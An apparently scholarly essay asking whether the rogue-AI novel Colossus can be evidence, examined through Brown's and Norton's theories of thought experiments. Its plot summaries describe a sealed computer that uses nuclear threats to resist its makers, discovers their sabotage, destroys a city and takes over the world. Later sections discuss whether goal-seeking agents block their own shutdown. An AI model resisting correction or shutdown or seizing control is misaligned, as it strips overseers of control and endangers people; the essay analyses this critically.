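# Whether a novel about rogue AI can be evidence: theories of thought experiments applied to fiction

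## What a thought experiment is and what a novel could be evidence for

A thought experiment is reasoning about an imagined case to test or support a claim. Einstein imagined a sealed lift to work out how gravity affects light. The moral philosopher Judith Thomson tested an argument against abortion by imagining a person who wakes up attached to a sick violinist and must stay attached for nine months to keep him alive. In *Thought Experiments* (2018), Stuart, Fehige and Brown credit the Danish physicist Hans Christian Ørsted with introducing the term to philosophy in 1811, though philosophers gave the subject little attention until the 1980s. They also list novels and films that might count as thought experiments, including *Animal Farm* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

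Many novels and films depict rogue AI, meaning an artificial system that acts against its makers' intentions and that they cannot correct or stop. If such a novel is a thought experiment, readers might learn something about real machines from it, much as Einstein learned something about light by imagining a lift. But philosophers disagree about how people learn from imagined cases, and what the novel could be evidence for depends a good deal on which of them is right.

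Most thought experiments go through the same stages: the thinker imagines a situation, sees what happens in it, and draws a conclusion. Stuart's *Thought Experiments* (2020) reports that there is no agreed definition beyond that. Some thought experiments only pose a question, and others only illustrate a theory that people already accept. The philosopher Tamar Gendler's definition is closer to what matters for evidence. It requires that the thinker reach the case through imagination, that the purpose be to confirm or disconfirm a hypothesis or theory, and that the case be more specific than the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) excludes planning a laboratory experiment in one's head. It adds that not every "what if" counts, since in a thought experiment the thinker seems to see or feel something happen.

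### Galileo's falling bodies

The most famous example is Galileo's argument about two falling stones, in *Two New Sciences* (1638). He argues against a rule he attributes to Aristotle, that a body's speed of fall is proportional to its weight, so that a stone ten times as heavy as another falls ten times as fast. The book is a dialogue in which Salviati speaks for Galileo and Simplicio for Aristotle. Fowler's *Galileo on Aristotle and Acceleration* reproduces the exchange in English.

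Salviati first gets Simplicio to agree to two things. Every falling body has a natural speed, which only force or resistance can change. And if someone ties a slow body to a fast one, the slow body will hold the fast one back while the fast one hurries the slow one along. Now suppose that a large stone falls with a speed of eight and a small one with a speed of four, and tie them together. By what Simplicio has just agreed to, the pair must fall at less than eight. But the pair is heavier than the large stone alone, so by Aristotle's rule it must fall at more than eight. (In strict proportion to weight it would fall at twelve, since the large stone weighs twice as much as the small one and the pair three times as much.) Writing H for the heavy stone, L for the light one and v for speed of fall, Simplicio has committed himself to both of these:

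v(L) < v(H+L) < v(H)

v(H+L) > v(H)

No pair of stones can do both, so the rule is false.

Simplicio objects that the small stone adds its weight to the large one, which should make it fall faster. Salviati answers that a load presses only on something that resists it. A man feels a weight on his shoulders while he holds it up, but he would feel nothing if he were falling as fast as the weight. So in free fall the small stone does not press on the large one and cannot speed it up.

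The second step replaces Aristotle's rule with the claim that all stones fall at the same speed. This removes the contradiction, because neither stone slows or speeds up the other, and the pair falls as fast as each would alone. The usual philosophical telling goes further. In the version in *Learning through fictional narratives in art and science* (Davies 2010), Galileo concludes that bodies of every kind fall at the same rate when no air or other medium resists them.

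Galileo's own conclusion at this point is narrower. Salviati says that large and small bodies fall at the same speed "provided they are of the same specific gravity", or density. This covers two stones but not a stone and a cork. Palmieri (2005), in *Spuntar lo scoglio più duro*, calls the version in the philosophical literature a cartoon and traces how Galileo extended his conclusion to bodies of different densities. In the 1590s Galileo already had the argument about joined bodies, but he still believed that a dense body would fall faster in a vacuum than a less dense one. By his own later account, he changed his mind because of a pattern in how bodies sink. Pure gold drops through mercury fifty or a hundred times as fast as a mixture of gold and silver that only just sinks in it. In water the gold arrives ahead by less than a tenth of the mixture's time, and in air, even from a height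 of a hundred braccia (arm's lengths), nobody could detect a difference. Since the gap shrank as the medium got thinner, Galileo conjectured that there would be none without a medium.

The thought experiment with the stones therefore refuted Aristotle and gave a replacement rule for bodies of the same density. The law for all bodies also required facts about mercury, water and air.

Even the refutation is puzzling, because Simplicio ends up with good reason to think that something he believed about real stones is false, although nobody has dropped a stone. (The third speaker, Sagredo, says that he has made the test with a cannonball and a musket ball, which landed less than a span apart, but Salviati's argument doesn't use this result.) Perhaps Simplicio already had all the information, but then we need to explain why he had to imagine the stones to see it. Otherwise, the knowledge reached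 him by some route other than the senses. James Robert Brown holds that in a few cases the mind perceives a law of nature directly, while John Norton holds that a thought experiment is an ordinary argument in picturesque form. Gendler thinks that imagining a particular case adds something no argument supplies. Catherine Elgin thinks that an imagined case can make a real pattern stand out, and Daniel Dennett warns that a well-built story can produce a conviction that nothing supports.

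The Roman poet Lucretius gave an early example of the kind of argument that worried Dennett. He asked his readers to imagine throwing a spear at the edge of the universe. If the spear flies on, that was not the edge; if it bounces back, something beyond the edge stopped it, and that thing is also in space. Lucretius concluded that space is infinite. The argument seems conclusive, but it overlooks the possibility that space is finite and has no edge, just as a circle has a finite length and no edge. Mathematicians later learned to describe a three-dimensional space of this kind.

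### The scenario of *Colossus*

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the imagined scenario of a thought experiment from the narrative that conveys it. In Galileo's scenario, a heavy body and a light one fall while joined. Davies has Galileo strap the bodies together at the top of a high tower, others use a cannonball and a musket ball, and Salviati doesn't say where his stones fall from. Each version leads to the same contradiction, which suggests that the tower is irrelevant to the argument. A thinker can also continue a scenario past the point where its narrator stopped, sometimes reaching a result that the narrator did not want.

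In a novel the narrative is much larger in proportion to the scenario. *Colossus* (1966), by the British writer D. F. Jones, is a convenient example because its plot fits in a paragraph. The United States of North America has built a computer, Colossus, which *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones* (Dellinger, 2019) describes as designed to react automatically to nuclear aggression. The President gladly gives it sole control of the country's missiles, despite the misgivings of its designer, Charles Forbin. SFFWorld's review, *Colossus by D. F. Jones*, quotes the official case for the machine, which is that it shows "no fear, no hate, no envy". Its builders have left out the usual safeguards because they would be weak points, and once it is started, "no human being can touch Colossus" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews, 1967). Colossus soon reports that the Soviet Union has a similar machine, Guardian,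 and asks for a link to it. The two governments agree, but they cut the link when they become frightened by how fast the machines are exchanging ideas. Each machine then fires a missile at the other side's territory and refuses to intercept the incoming one until the link is restored. The governments give in. Forbin and his allies try to disable the warheads gradually under cover of routine maintenance, but Colossus finds out and detonates a tampered warhead in its silo, destroying Los Angeles. By the end of the book it controls the world, and it assures Forbin that he will come to respect and love it.

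Leave out Forbin, the President, and the sham love affair through which Forbin smuggles messages to his colleagues, and a short scenario remains. A state gives a computer sole control of its nuclear weapons and seals it against interference, so that no enemy can disable it. The computer then uses the weapons to prevent the state from taking control back. (Philosophers dispute whether a reader may leave out so much and still be talking about the novel.)

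### Four things the novel might support

People may cite a novel about rogue AI to argue for quite different claims, some of which need more support than others.

The weakest is a possibility claim, that an event of this kind could happen, in this case that a state could lose control of its nuclear weapons to its own defence computer. One coherent case is enough to refute a statement that rules such an event out, and the philosopher Roy Sorensen thinks a whole class of thought experiments serves this purpose. The President in *Colossus* assumes that a machine without fear or temper must be safe. If the scenario is coherent, that assumption is false, because Colossus threatens cities without any sign of either. But a coherent story can still require a machine that no engineer could build, and someone who says that rogue AI could happen usually means more than that the idea is coherent.

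A conditional claim states what would follow if certain conditions held. For *Colossus*, the claim might be that if a state gave a capable computer sole control of its missiles and removed every means of switching it off, and the computer came to want something the state opposed, the state would be unable to stop it. *Learning from Fiction* (Currie, Ferguson and colleagues, 2024) discusses a close parallel, the film *Fail Safe* (1964), which purports to show how an accidental nuclear attack on the Soviet Union could occur despite the controls then in place at American bomber command. Planners do something similar when they imagine a plan going wrong so that they can fix it in time. The exercise can be informative even though the events are not real. The description of the controls does have to be accurate, though, and it is widely accepted that *Fail Safe* got the actual procedures wrong.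 *Colossus* has no real system to misdescribe, since Jones invented both the machine and its controls. Its value as evidence depends instead on whether a machine under those conditions would behave as it does in the novel.

Anyone who treats the novel as a forecast needs a likelihood claim, which says that the event will probably happen in the real world. This is much harder to support with a story. A reader can fully accept the conditional claim and still think the event very unlikely, believing that no government would ever meet the conditions. Mark Yon, who reviewed the novel for SFFWorld, has similar doubts. He finds the characters too trusting, expects that real builders would insist on years of testing and numerous safeguards, and thinks the novel's reasons for having none are plausible but not great. *Miščević On Thought Experiments* (Davies 2024) sets out a more general objection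 by the philosopher Jerome Stolnitz. A work of fiction offers one example, which is not real and which the author has arranged to make the point. Stolnitz thinks a reader can take away at most an interesting hypothesis to test by other means. His objection seems right about likelihood claims, because Jones decided that the sabotage would fail, and that decision is not evidence of how often sabotage fails. The objection has less force against a possibility claim, which needs only one example.

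The last candidate is understanding, a grasp of how the parts of a subject relate to one another. A person can gain it without learning any new fact. Newton imagined a cannon on a mountain firing balls faster and faster until one falls all the way round the earth. Someone who could already calculate the moon's orbit may see from this, for the first time, that the moon is falling. A reader of *Colossus* might similarly come to see that a seal that keeps out enemies also keeps out the makers, so the feature that made the machine trustworthy as a deterrent also made it impossible to correct. Currie and colleagues mention one account of what it is to understand an event: being able to judge how things would have gone if the event had been slightly different, or what would have prevented it. By that measure, a reader understands the scenario if they can say whether the outcome would have been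 different if Guardian had not existed, or if Forbin had kept an off switch.

### Persuasion and Davies's paradox

A reader can finish *Colossus* more worried about weapons computers without having gained a reason to be. Evidential force is how much something justifies a person in raising or lowering their confidence in a claim. Persuasive force is how much it actually changes their confidence, and a dull engineering memo may have none even if its evidential force is strong. Kirkus Reviews was judging persuasive force when it called the novel's impact "stunning". Giving an outlook to a likeable character is a familiar way to persuade without evidence, as Currie and colleagues point out. Forbin is thoughtful and has doubts from the start, while the President is short, overweight and impatient with those doubts. A reader will naturally side with Forbin, and so with his view of the machine,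 though the two men's looks and manners have no bearing on whether it was safe.

Novels can also give readers reasons for belief in the way witnesses do. Readers of Hilary Mantel's *Bring Up the Bodies* may reasonably believe that Anne Boleyn was tried and executed for treason, because historical novelists by convention keep to the major known events. They have less reason to adopt Mantel's view of Boleyn's character, where the record is unclear and novelists allow themselves to speculate. Jones's readers have no such convention to rely on, and no machine like Colossus existed for Jones to report on. Any reason the novel gives them has to come from working through the scenario and seeing what follows, as Simplicio does with the stones.

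Those who defend learning from fiction often argue that novels are thought experiments, which scientists and philosophers use with success. But critics of thought experiments object that the cases are fictional, so nobody observed anything and nobody can have learned anything about the world. This is the same objection that the defenders of novels are trying to answer. Davies pointed out this oddity in 2010, and Borstner and Todorović (2025) take it as their starting point in *Thought Experiments, Fictions, and Irrelevant Details*. If the critics are right, the defence fails, because it puts novels in a class that is open to the same objection.

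Davies (2007), in *Thought Experiments and Fictional Narratives*, had already treated the two problems as parallel and asked whether a defence of thought experiments in science would carry over to fiction. He later argues that calling a novel an extended thought experiment helps against Stolnitz only if somebody first answers the same complaint about thought experiments in science and philosophy, and that even then there are further questions about how people read novels. He thinks the most promising answer is that people who follow such a narrative build a mental model of the situation, which they can run forward to see what happens, and that they draw on knowledge of the world they could not have put into words. Salviati's appeal to the feeling of a load on one's shoulders seems to rely on this kind of knowledge. It is much less clear whether readers have comparable experience with machines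 like Colossus.

If a novel counts as evidence only because it is a thought experiment, it can be no better evidence than thought experiments are. Borstner and Todorović argue that if thought experiments are valuable as arguments or as mental models, and novels are thought experiments, then novels are valuable in the same way. But they deny that novels are thought experiments.

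## Brown's view that some thought experiments reveal laws of nature

James Robert Brown, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, has argued since 1986 that a few thought experiments let people perceive laws of nature with the mind alone. On this view, an imagined case can take the place of an observation. A novel about rogue AI might then be strong evidence if there is a law about such machines and imagining the story lets readers perceive it. Brown's examples come from physics and mathematics, so applying his view to a novel means stretching it beyond those fields.

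### Thought experiments that refute, construct, or do both

Brown sorts thought experiments by what they do to theories. Destructive ones count against a theory. Some show that the theory contradicts itself, as Galileo does with Aristotle's rule, and others show that it conflicts with something else people believe. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger imagined a cat shut in a steel chamber with a flask of poison that breaks if a radioactive atom decays. One reading of quantum theory implies that after an hour the cat is a blend of living and dead. This isn't a contradiction within the theory, but it conflicts with the universal belief that a cat is either alive or dead.

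Brown divides constructive thought experiments, which support a theory, into three kinds, listed by Rowbottom in *Intuitions in Science* (2014). A mediative thought experiment helps people work out or picture what an existing theory implies, as Newton's cannon does for the moon's orbit. A conjectural one establishes a phenomenon that then needs explaining. For example, Newton imagined a universe containing only two spheres joined by a taut cord. The spheres do not come together, and Newton explained this by saying that they are rotating relative to space itself.

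A direct thought experiment leads straight to a new theory. Brown's example comes from Simon Stevin, a contemporary of Galileo, who imagined a chain lying over the two frictionless slopes of a triangular prism. It is hard to say whether the chain would slide, but suppose someone adds links underneath to close it into a loop. If the loop moved, it would go round forever, which is impossible, so it must stay still. The added links hang symmetrically and pull equally on both sides, so removing them would not disturb the balance. The original chain must therefore have been balanced too.

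The few Platonic thought experiments are both destructive and direct, meaning that they refute one theory and establish its replacement. Mettini (2018), in *Experimentos mentales y conocimiento a priori*, finds three examples in Brown's work: Galileo's falling bodies, an argument about quantum mechanics by Einstein and two colleagues, and Leibniz's argument against the Cartesians, the followers of Descartes. The Cartesians measured a body's moving force by its mass times its speed. Leibniz got them to accept that a falling body gains just enough force to climb back to where it started, and that lifting one kilogram four metres takes as much force as lifting four kilograms one metre. So a one-kilogram body that falls four metres must gain the same force as a four-kilogram body that falls one metre. By Galileo's law of fall, the lighter body lands twice as fast. If the slower speed is one unit,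 mass times speed is 2 for the light body and 4 for the heavy one, while mass times the square of the speed is 4 for both. Mettini objects that this is a calculation from Galileo's law, and that Brown never identifies the point at which anybody perceives anything.

Rowbottom objects instead that Brown can count Stevin's case as direct and not Platonic only because nobody happened to hold a rival theory for it to destroy. If someone had, the same reasoning would have been Platonic, yet whether a person perceives a law can hardly depend on what other people believed beforehand.

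Brown later added a chapter on counter thought experiments to *The Laboratory of the Mind* (first edition 1991). These attack another thought experiment by describing a different outcome for the same scenario. The physicist Ernst Mach answered Newton's thought experiment about two spheres joined by a cord in this way. He thought that in an otherwise empty universe, the tension in the cord would pull the spheres together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a counter thought experiment, like a defence lawyer's alternative story, only has to be plausible enough to raise a reasonable doubt.

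### Why Brown thinks Galileo's result is a priori

A priori knowledge is knowledge whose justification does not depend on the senses. Brown, in *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism* (2004), gives two reasons for thinking that Galileo's result is a priori. First, nobody collects new data between giving up Aristotle's theory and accepting Galileo's. Second, the result is not a truth of logic, because bodies could have fallen according to their colour, with red things faster than blue ones. Galileo's argument would not refute that theory, since tying two red stones together does not make the pair redder than either stone.

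Brown points out that Galileo's argument works for any extensive property, meaning one that adds up when bodies are joined. Weight is extensive, because joining two bodies of 50 kilograms makes one of 100. Colour and temperature are intensive, so joining two bodies at 50 degrees does not make one at 100 degrees. Suppose that bodies fall faster the more they have of some extensive property X. Two joined bodies have more X than either alone, so they should fall faster than both, yet the slower body should also hold the faster one back. The argument therefore rules out any theory on which bodies fall faster the more weight, volume or other extensive property they have. Brown thinks this conclusion goes too far beyond what people have experienced to have come from experience.

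But density is also intensive, since two stones of the same density make a pair of that density. The argument therefore cannot rule out a world in which denser bodies fall faster, which is a problem for Brown. Galileo still believed that denser bodies fall faster when he already had the argument, and he changed his mind because of how bodies sink in different liquids. Brown could reply that Galileo perceived the law only dimly at first, but the history fits better with the simpler explanation that Galileo reached the general law by reasoning from data.

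### How a mind could perceive a law

Brown takes the idea of non-sensory perception from the logician Kurt Gödel. Gödel held that mathematical objects such as sets exist whether or not anyone thinks about them, and that people have something like a perception of them, because "the axioms force themselves upon us as being true". Brown calls this perception intuition. It is fallible, as eyesight is. For example, set theorists accepted a seemingly obvious principle about sets until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from it.

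Brown also needs laws of nature to be something intuition could reach. He rejects David Hume's view that a law is a regularity people have noticed and come to expect, because it would count some accidents as laws. If every book that ever enters Bob's office happens to be in English, people may come to expect it, but it is not a law. Brown prefers a theory that David Armstrong, Fred Dretske and Michael Tooley developed separately, on which a law is a relation between universals, meaning properties considered apart from the things that have them. If it is a law that Fs are Gs, then F-ness necessitates G-ness, written N(F,G). This entails that every F is a G, but every F could also be a G by coincidence, without any such law. The necessitation is also contingent, meaning F-ness might have necessitated something else. In Tooley's version, which Brown adopts, universals exist outside space and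 time.

Brown argues that people can intuit some abstract things and that laws of nature are abstract, so people may be able to intuit laws. Someone following Galileo's argument pictures two falling bodies and, on Brown's account, also perceives the law that governs them.

Brown's most ambitious evidence for the role of intuition comes from mathematics. The continuum hypothesis states that the infinity of points on a line is the next size up from the infinity of whole numbers. If so, the points can be put in an order where each has no more predecessors than there are whole numbers. A set that small takes up no length, so a randomly thrown dart has zero probability of hitting it. If two darts are thrown independently, each therefore has zero probability of landing on a predecessor of the point the other hits. Yet one of the two points must come before the other, so an event of probability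 zero happens every time. The mathematician Christopher Freiling concluded in 1986 that the hypothesis is false. The standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it, so Brown infers that Freiling's reasoning is not a deduction from them and must include an intuition, perhaps of the darts' randomness. He admits that he isn't sure where the intuition occurs, and that only a minority of mathematicians accept the result.

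### Objections and replies

Grundmann (2015), in *Platonism and the A Priori in Thought Experiments*, rejects the inference from "no new data" to "a priori", because a thought experiment may rely on old data. Galileo's refutation needs the premise that a slow body holds back a fast one tied to it, which Aristotle's rule does not imply. An Aristotelian could have insisted that the pair falls faster than either body alone. The premise is most believable if a flexible rope joins the two, but then it is less clear that they count as one heavier body. Grundmann allows that people can follow Galileo without knowing any general rule about how the speeds of joined bodies combine, but they may still be using an imagination trained by experience. A hiker can imagine jumping across a stream and tell whether the jump would succeed, without inferring this from premises. This knowledge is still empirical,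 because the hiker's skill came from experience.

Grundmann also questions the step from mathematics to laws. The fact that people can intuit numbers does not show that they can intuit laws, just as the fact that they can see some light waves does not show that they can see ultraviolet. Perhaps Brown means only that intuiting numbers makes it likely that people can intuit laws, but the two are not very alike. Brown's laws, unlike mathematical truths, could have been otherwise, so a person has to look at the world to find out which ones hold. Brown also has no explanation of why physicists, if they can intuit laws, have learned so few that way. He could avoid the problem of contingency by holding that the laws of nature are necessary, but he would then have to explain why it seems so easy to conceive of different ones, such as a law on which light travels at twice its actual speed.

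A more common complaint is that Brown offers no test for telling a good intuition from a bad one, whereas people know a good deal about when eyesight goes wrong and can explain optical illusions. Mettini argues that if an axiom seems obvious to one mathematician and doubtful to another, intuition alone cannot settle the matter. Brown answers that sense perception is also fallible and partly mysterious. Physiologists can follow a signal from the retina to the visual cortex, but not from there to the belief that there is a tree outside. People in antiquity knew many things by sight even though their theories of vision were badly mistaken. This is a fair answer to the demand for a mechanism, but it does less to meet the demand for a test, because someone in antiquity who doubted their eyes could check by touching the tree.

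Rowbottom agrees that perception is mysterious and grants Brown universals and mathematical intuition, but he still finds no account of how anyone notices a contingent connection between two universals. An empiricist can say that people notice two properties occurring together and miss the connection when they aren't paying attention.

Critics also find the ontology extravagant because it posits a realm of abstract objects to explain a handful of thought experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that positing these objects is justified if they belong to the best explanation of how those thought experiments succeed. That is reasonable, but trained imagination seems to explain the physical cases with fewer assumptions. Stuart (2012), in *James R. Brown, The Laboratory of the Mind*, notes that the theory of laws Brown relies on has lost support to rival theories since 1991,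 though he thinks Brown could adapt his view to some of them.

Grundmann does not think any of the general objections is fatal when the truths in question are necessary. A true belief about something that could not have been different cannot become false through a change in the facts, so it may be reliable even though nothing abstract caused it. Brown's view is therefore easier to defend for mathematics than for claims about how stones fall.

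### Is there a law for a reader of *Colossus* to perceive?

*Colossus* has the outward form of a Platonic thought experiment. It counts against the President's belief that an unemotional machine must be safe, and suggests instead that a machine is dangerous if it has a goal and the power to pursue it, whether or not it has emotions. The reader moves from the first belief to the second without collecting new data.

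But there may be no law about what Colossus does. How a computer behaves when its makers try to disconnect it depends on how they built it and, for many systems today, how they trained it. The laws of physics allow it either to launch a missile or to shut down. Stuart points out that a field outside physics and mathematics can have Platonic thought experiments only if it has laws of its own. Brown suggests that chemistry may have few thought experiments because it lacks such laws, and computer engineering seems to lack them too. Even if every defence computer ever built turned on its makers, this could be an accident like the books in Bob's office, perhaps because they all shared one faulty design.

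It is also easy to produce a counter thought experiment in which the two governments cut the link and Colossus records a fault, warns that the country's defences are weaker, and waits for instructions. Nothing about this version seems impossible, whereas nobody can imagine a pair of stones falling both faster and slower than the large stone alone. By the courtroom standard, this version is enough to cast doubt on the claim that Jones's readers have perceived how such a machine must behave.

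A defender of Brown might say that the novel shows a more abstract truth about any agent with a goal and an off switch. The agent cannot pursue its goal once it is off, so it will prevent anyone from switching it off if it can. This principle applies to agents of any material and does not involve missiles or governments. It resembles a theorem more than a law of physics, so it belongs with the necessary truths for which Brown's view is most defensible. Stuart expects Brown would happily admit abstract truths in other fields, such as ethics or metaphysics, and agency could be another such field.

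As it stands, however, the principle is false. An agent whose goal is to do what its operators want has a reason to let them switch it off, and an agent that has finished its only task has no reason to object. To repair the principle, one has to add that the agent expects to achieve its goal better by staying on, that it gives no weight to its makers' wishes, that it knows about the switch and can easily block it, and that it always does what best serves its goal. The conclusion then follows by logic, so Brown's second reason for finding Galileo's result remarkable, that it was not a logical truth, no longer applies. A reader could also reach the conclusion by argument, which is how Norton thinks all thought experiments work. Brown replies to such reconstructions that even if counting molecules always gave the right answer about which of two people was bigger, it would not follow that anyone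 judges size that way. A reader of *Colossus* may therefore see the principle at a glance, but would be no better justified than someone who had worked through the steps, and would still have to find out from engineers whether any real machine meets the conditions.

On Brown's view, the novel can therefore support a possibility claim, but only in the way that any destructive thought experiment does. The reader can see that the President is wrong without perceiving a law. For the conditional claim, the novel could at most support the repaired principle about agents, not plot details such as the failure of the sabotage. The novel might also serve as a mediative thought experiment, improving a reader's understanding by making vivid a principle that the reader already has grounds to accept.

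Even if Brown is entirely right, his view doesn't support the likelihood claim. On Tooley's version of the theory, a law can exist even if nothing ever falls under it. A reader who perceived a law about agents and off switches would still not know whether any government will build such an agent and give it missiles.

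## Norton's view that a thought experiment is worth what its argument is worth

John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, has a simpler explanation of Galileo's success than Brown's. On his view, which philosophers call the argument view, someone who follows Salviati is working through an argument, not perceiving a law, and the falling stones make the argument easier to follow. A thought experiment can therefore go wrong in the ways any argument can, through a false premise or a bad inference, and it gives no more reason to believe its conclusion than the argument does. On this view, one has to write out the argument in *Colossus* and check its premises to find out what the novel is evidence for.

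Norton, in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism* (2004), starts from empiricism, the view that people can learn about the world only through experience. Pure thought can only transform what the thinker already knows, and the result is worth believing only if the transformation preserves truth, as deduction does, or makes truth likely, as good induction does. Argument is the only means Norton knows of for doing either.

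Norton draws two conclusions. The first, about justification, is that anyone can rebuild a thought experiment as an argument from stated or unstated assumptions, and that this argument supplies all the reason there is to believe the outcome. Scientists could therefore give up thought experiments and still prove everything they can prove now, although the replacement arguments might be harder to follow. Norton calls this the elimination thesis.

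Norton's other conclusion, about psychology, is that people who perform a thought experiment are carrying out an argument, often with some steps skipped and some premises unspoken. He concedes that it might be more cautious to leave this question to psychologists, but he accepts the conclusion because thought experiments seem to reach exactly as far as arguments do. Similarly, if a clairvoyant only ever predicted things that were printed in an old school yearbook, we would suspect the clairvoyant of having read it. Someone who doubts this psychological conclusion can still accept the one about justification, which is what matters for evidence.

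### Rebuilding a thought experiment

Norton's method is easiest to see on a thought experiment that Einstein used in about 1912 while working towards general relativity. According to special relativity, a moving object contracts in the direction of its motion. Einstein imagined a spinning disk and an observer who measures it by laying small rods across it and around its rim. The rods that lie across the disk move at right angles to their length, so they do not contract. The rods along the rim move lengthwise and do contract, so it takes more of them to go all the way round. Norton writes this out as follows, here slightly shortened:

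- D1. In Euclidean geometry, the circumference of a disk is π times its diameter. (Premise)
- D2. The geometry of a disk that is not rotating is Euclidean. (Premise)
- D3. A rod laid across a rotating disk moves at right angles to its length and keeps that length. (Premise, from special relativity)
- D4. A rod laid along the rim moves in the direction of its length and contracts. (Premise, from special relativity)
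- D5. Therefore the measured circumference of a rotating disk is more than π times its measured diameter. (From D2, D3 and D4)
- D6. Therefore the geometry of a rotating disk is not Euclidean. (From D1 and D5)

All the information about the physical world comes from D2, D3 and D4, which physicists accept because of earlier observations and experiments. The disk could be any size or material.

Rebuilding an argument can also expose a gap in it. Brown thinks that Freiling's argument about two darts must include an intuition, because nobody can deduce its conclusion from the standard axioms. Norton (2004), in *On Thought Experiments*, rebuilds it as an informal argument by analogy with real dartboards and concludes that it fails. Once the first dart has landed, the second has zero probability of hitting one of the first point's predecessors. The second dart therefore almost certainly hits a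 point later in the order, which makes the first point a predecessor of the second. But the argument requires that neither point precede the other. People overlook this conflict because the two darts seem interchangeable.

On Norton's view, vivid detail adds nothing to the justification for a thought experiment's conclusion. Norton imagines connecting an electric motor to a generator and feeding the current back into the motor, with a shiny brass meter that shows power left over. Nobody should conclude that machines can create energy, since Norton chose what the meter would show. Likewise, a detailed account of how Colossus discovers the sabotage is no evidence that a real machine would discover it.

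### Why contradictory pairs matter

When one thought experiment supports a claim and another supports its denial, Norton calls the second an anti thought experiment. In the one for Einstein's disk, the disk consists of thin rings, one inside another. When they spin, each ring contracts along its length but not across its width, so the disk keeps its diameter while its circumference shrinks to *less* than π times the diameter.

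Norton thinks any theory of thought experiments has to explain what went wrong inside the one that failed, and that knowing from another source that its result is false is not enough. The argument view can explain this easily, since at least one of the two arguments has a false premise or a bad step. Here, the version with rings assumes that a rigid ring can start spinning and stay rigid, but according to special relativity it would shatter.

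These pairs also give Norton a reason for the argument view that doesn't depend on empiricism. Some thought experiments fail, yet people sometimes have good grounds to trust one. They can't be relying on a good track record, because people have found thought experiments to support almost every scientific theory, including very bad ones. The author's reputation shouldn't matter either, since a thought experiment ought to convince a reader who doesn't know who wrote it. So the good ones must share a recognisable structure that can hold different details, just as Einstein's lift could be wood, steel or brass. A system of such structures is a logic, in a very broad sense. Norton concludes that if people can use thought experiments reliably, then thought experiments are arguments or can be rebuilt as them. He calls this the reliability thesis.

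Norton treats mental models the same way. Someone who knows that a fork is to the left of a plate and a knife is to its right can picture the table and see that the fork is to the left of the knife. The picture is reliable because any three objects in a row fit the same template, and a set of such templates is a logic in Norton's sense. Stuart (2020), in *The Material Theory of Induction and the Epistemology of Thought Experiments*, worries that this makes the view trivial. Norton even counts reasoning that only some future logic will be able to classify, so almost any inference could turn out to be an argument by definition. This is a fair complaint about the claim that thought experiments *are* arguments, but it matters less to someone who only wants to use the method on a novel, because writing out the premises is useful whatever one calls the result.

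### *Colossus* as an argument

Norton restricts his claims to thought experiments in science, though he expects them to hold elsewhere. His method gives something like this for the novel:

- C1. A state gives a computer sole control of its nuclear missiles. (Plot)
- C2. The builders seal the computer so that nobody can switch it off or alter it. (Plot)
- C3. The computer comes to want something that the state refuses. (Plot; carries weight)
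- C4. After its makers object, it keeps pursuing what it wants by any means it controls. (Plot; carries weight)
- C5. Whoever controls nuclear missiles can destroy cities. (Common knowledge)
- C6. A government will usually give in rather than lose its cities. (Common knowledge, though less certain)
- C7. The computer discovers secret attempts to disarm it before they succeed. (Plot; carries weight)
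- C8. Therefore this state cannot take back control. (From C1 to C7)
- C9. The case is typical: any computer capable of the job would resemble this one in C3, C4 and C7. (Unstated; carries weight)
- C10. Therefore any state that gave a capable computer sole control of its missiles, and sealed it, would lose control of them. (From C8 and C9)

The argument through C8 leaves little to dispute, because it concerns an invented state and an invented computer, and Jones can stipulate what he likes about them. A reader who wants to learn something about real computers needs C9, which Jones never has to defend because it isn't part of the plot.

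Premises like C9 are common in science too. In *The Worst Thought Experiment* (2018), Norton describes two conventions that readers of thought experiments accept without much reflection, which are that the author may leave out complications and that the chosen case is typical. He blames the misuse of both for the failure of the physicist Leo Szilard's famous thought experiment about a one-molecule gas. Readers have even less reason to presume that a novelist's case is typical, because novelists need cases that make interesting stories. A computer that did its job quietly for thirty years might be far more typical than Colossus, but a novel about it would be dull.

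One can rely less on C9 by moving some of the plot into the conclusion's condition. Adding C3 changes the conclusion to the claim that a state could not stop such a computer *if* the computer came to want something the state opposed. C4 and C7 can be added too. Each addition makes the conclusion safer but less informative, until it amounts to the claim that a state cannot stop a computer it has no means of stopping.

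A possibility claim needs less support. To show that the idea is coherent, C1 to C7 only have to be consistent with one another, and they seem to be. The stronger claim that engineers could build such a machine needs facts about engineering. A likelihood claim needs premises about how often governments would do what C1 and C2 describe, and the list has none. Norton says he is not concerned with the other merits of thought experiments, so he can allow that a reader understands C1 to C8 better from the novel than from the list.

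Even when readers agree that something in a story has gone wrong, they may blame the wrong premise. In Norton's example from special relativity, a rod cut from a metal plate just fits the slot it leaves, and it glides towards the slot at an angle. For an observer on the plate, the moving rod contracts and passes through easily. For an observer on the rod, the slot moves and contracts, so the rod seems too long to pass. The rod does get through, and the mistake is to assume that the rod and the slot are parallel for both observers. They are parallel for the observer on the plate, but tilted relative to each other for the observer on the rod. The natural reaction, however, is to reject a different premise, that moving objects really contract.

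A reader of *Colossus* would most obviously blame the President's belief that a machine without emotions must be safe, but could instead blame the seal, the decision to give one system sole control, or the link to Guardian. These explanations lead to very different advice about real machines, yet Jones's plot would go wrong in the same way whichever of them was correct.

### The Culture novels as an anti thought experiment

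The Scottish writer Iain M. Banks imagined a much happier outcome in his Culture novels, which began with *Consider Phlebas* (1987). The Culture is a civilisation spread across many star systems. Its ships and habitats are run by machines called Minds, which are far more intelligent than any human. People could not overpower a Mind, yet they live long and comfortable lives and mostly do as they please. A reader of Banks might conclude that handing control to a superior machine leads to something close to paradise, rather than the tyranny a reader of *Colossus* might infer.

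The two are compatible as possibility claims, since some superior machines might be tyrants and others kind. They conflict only when each reader adds a premise like C9 and takes the machines in the story to be typical. At least one of the two arguments must then have a false premise, and quite possibly both do, because a single exception makes a premise about all capable machines false.

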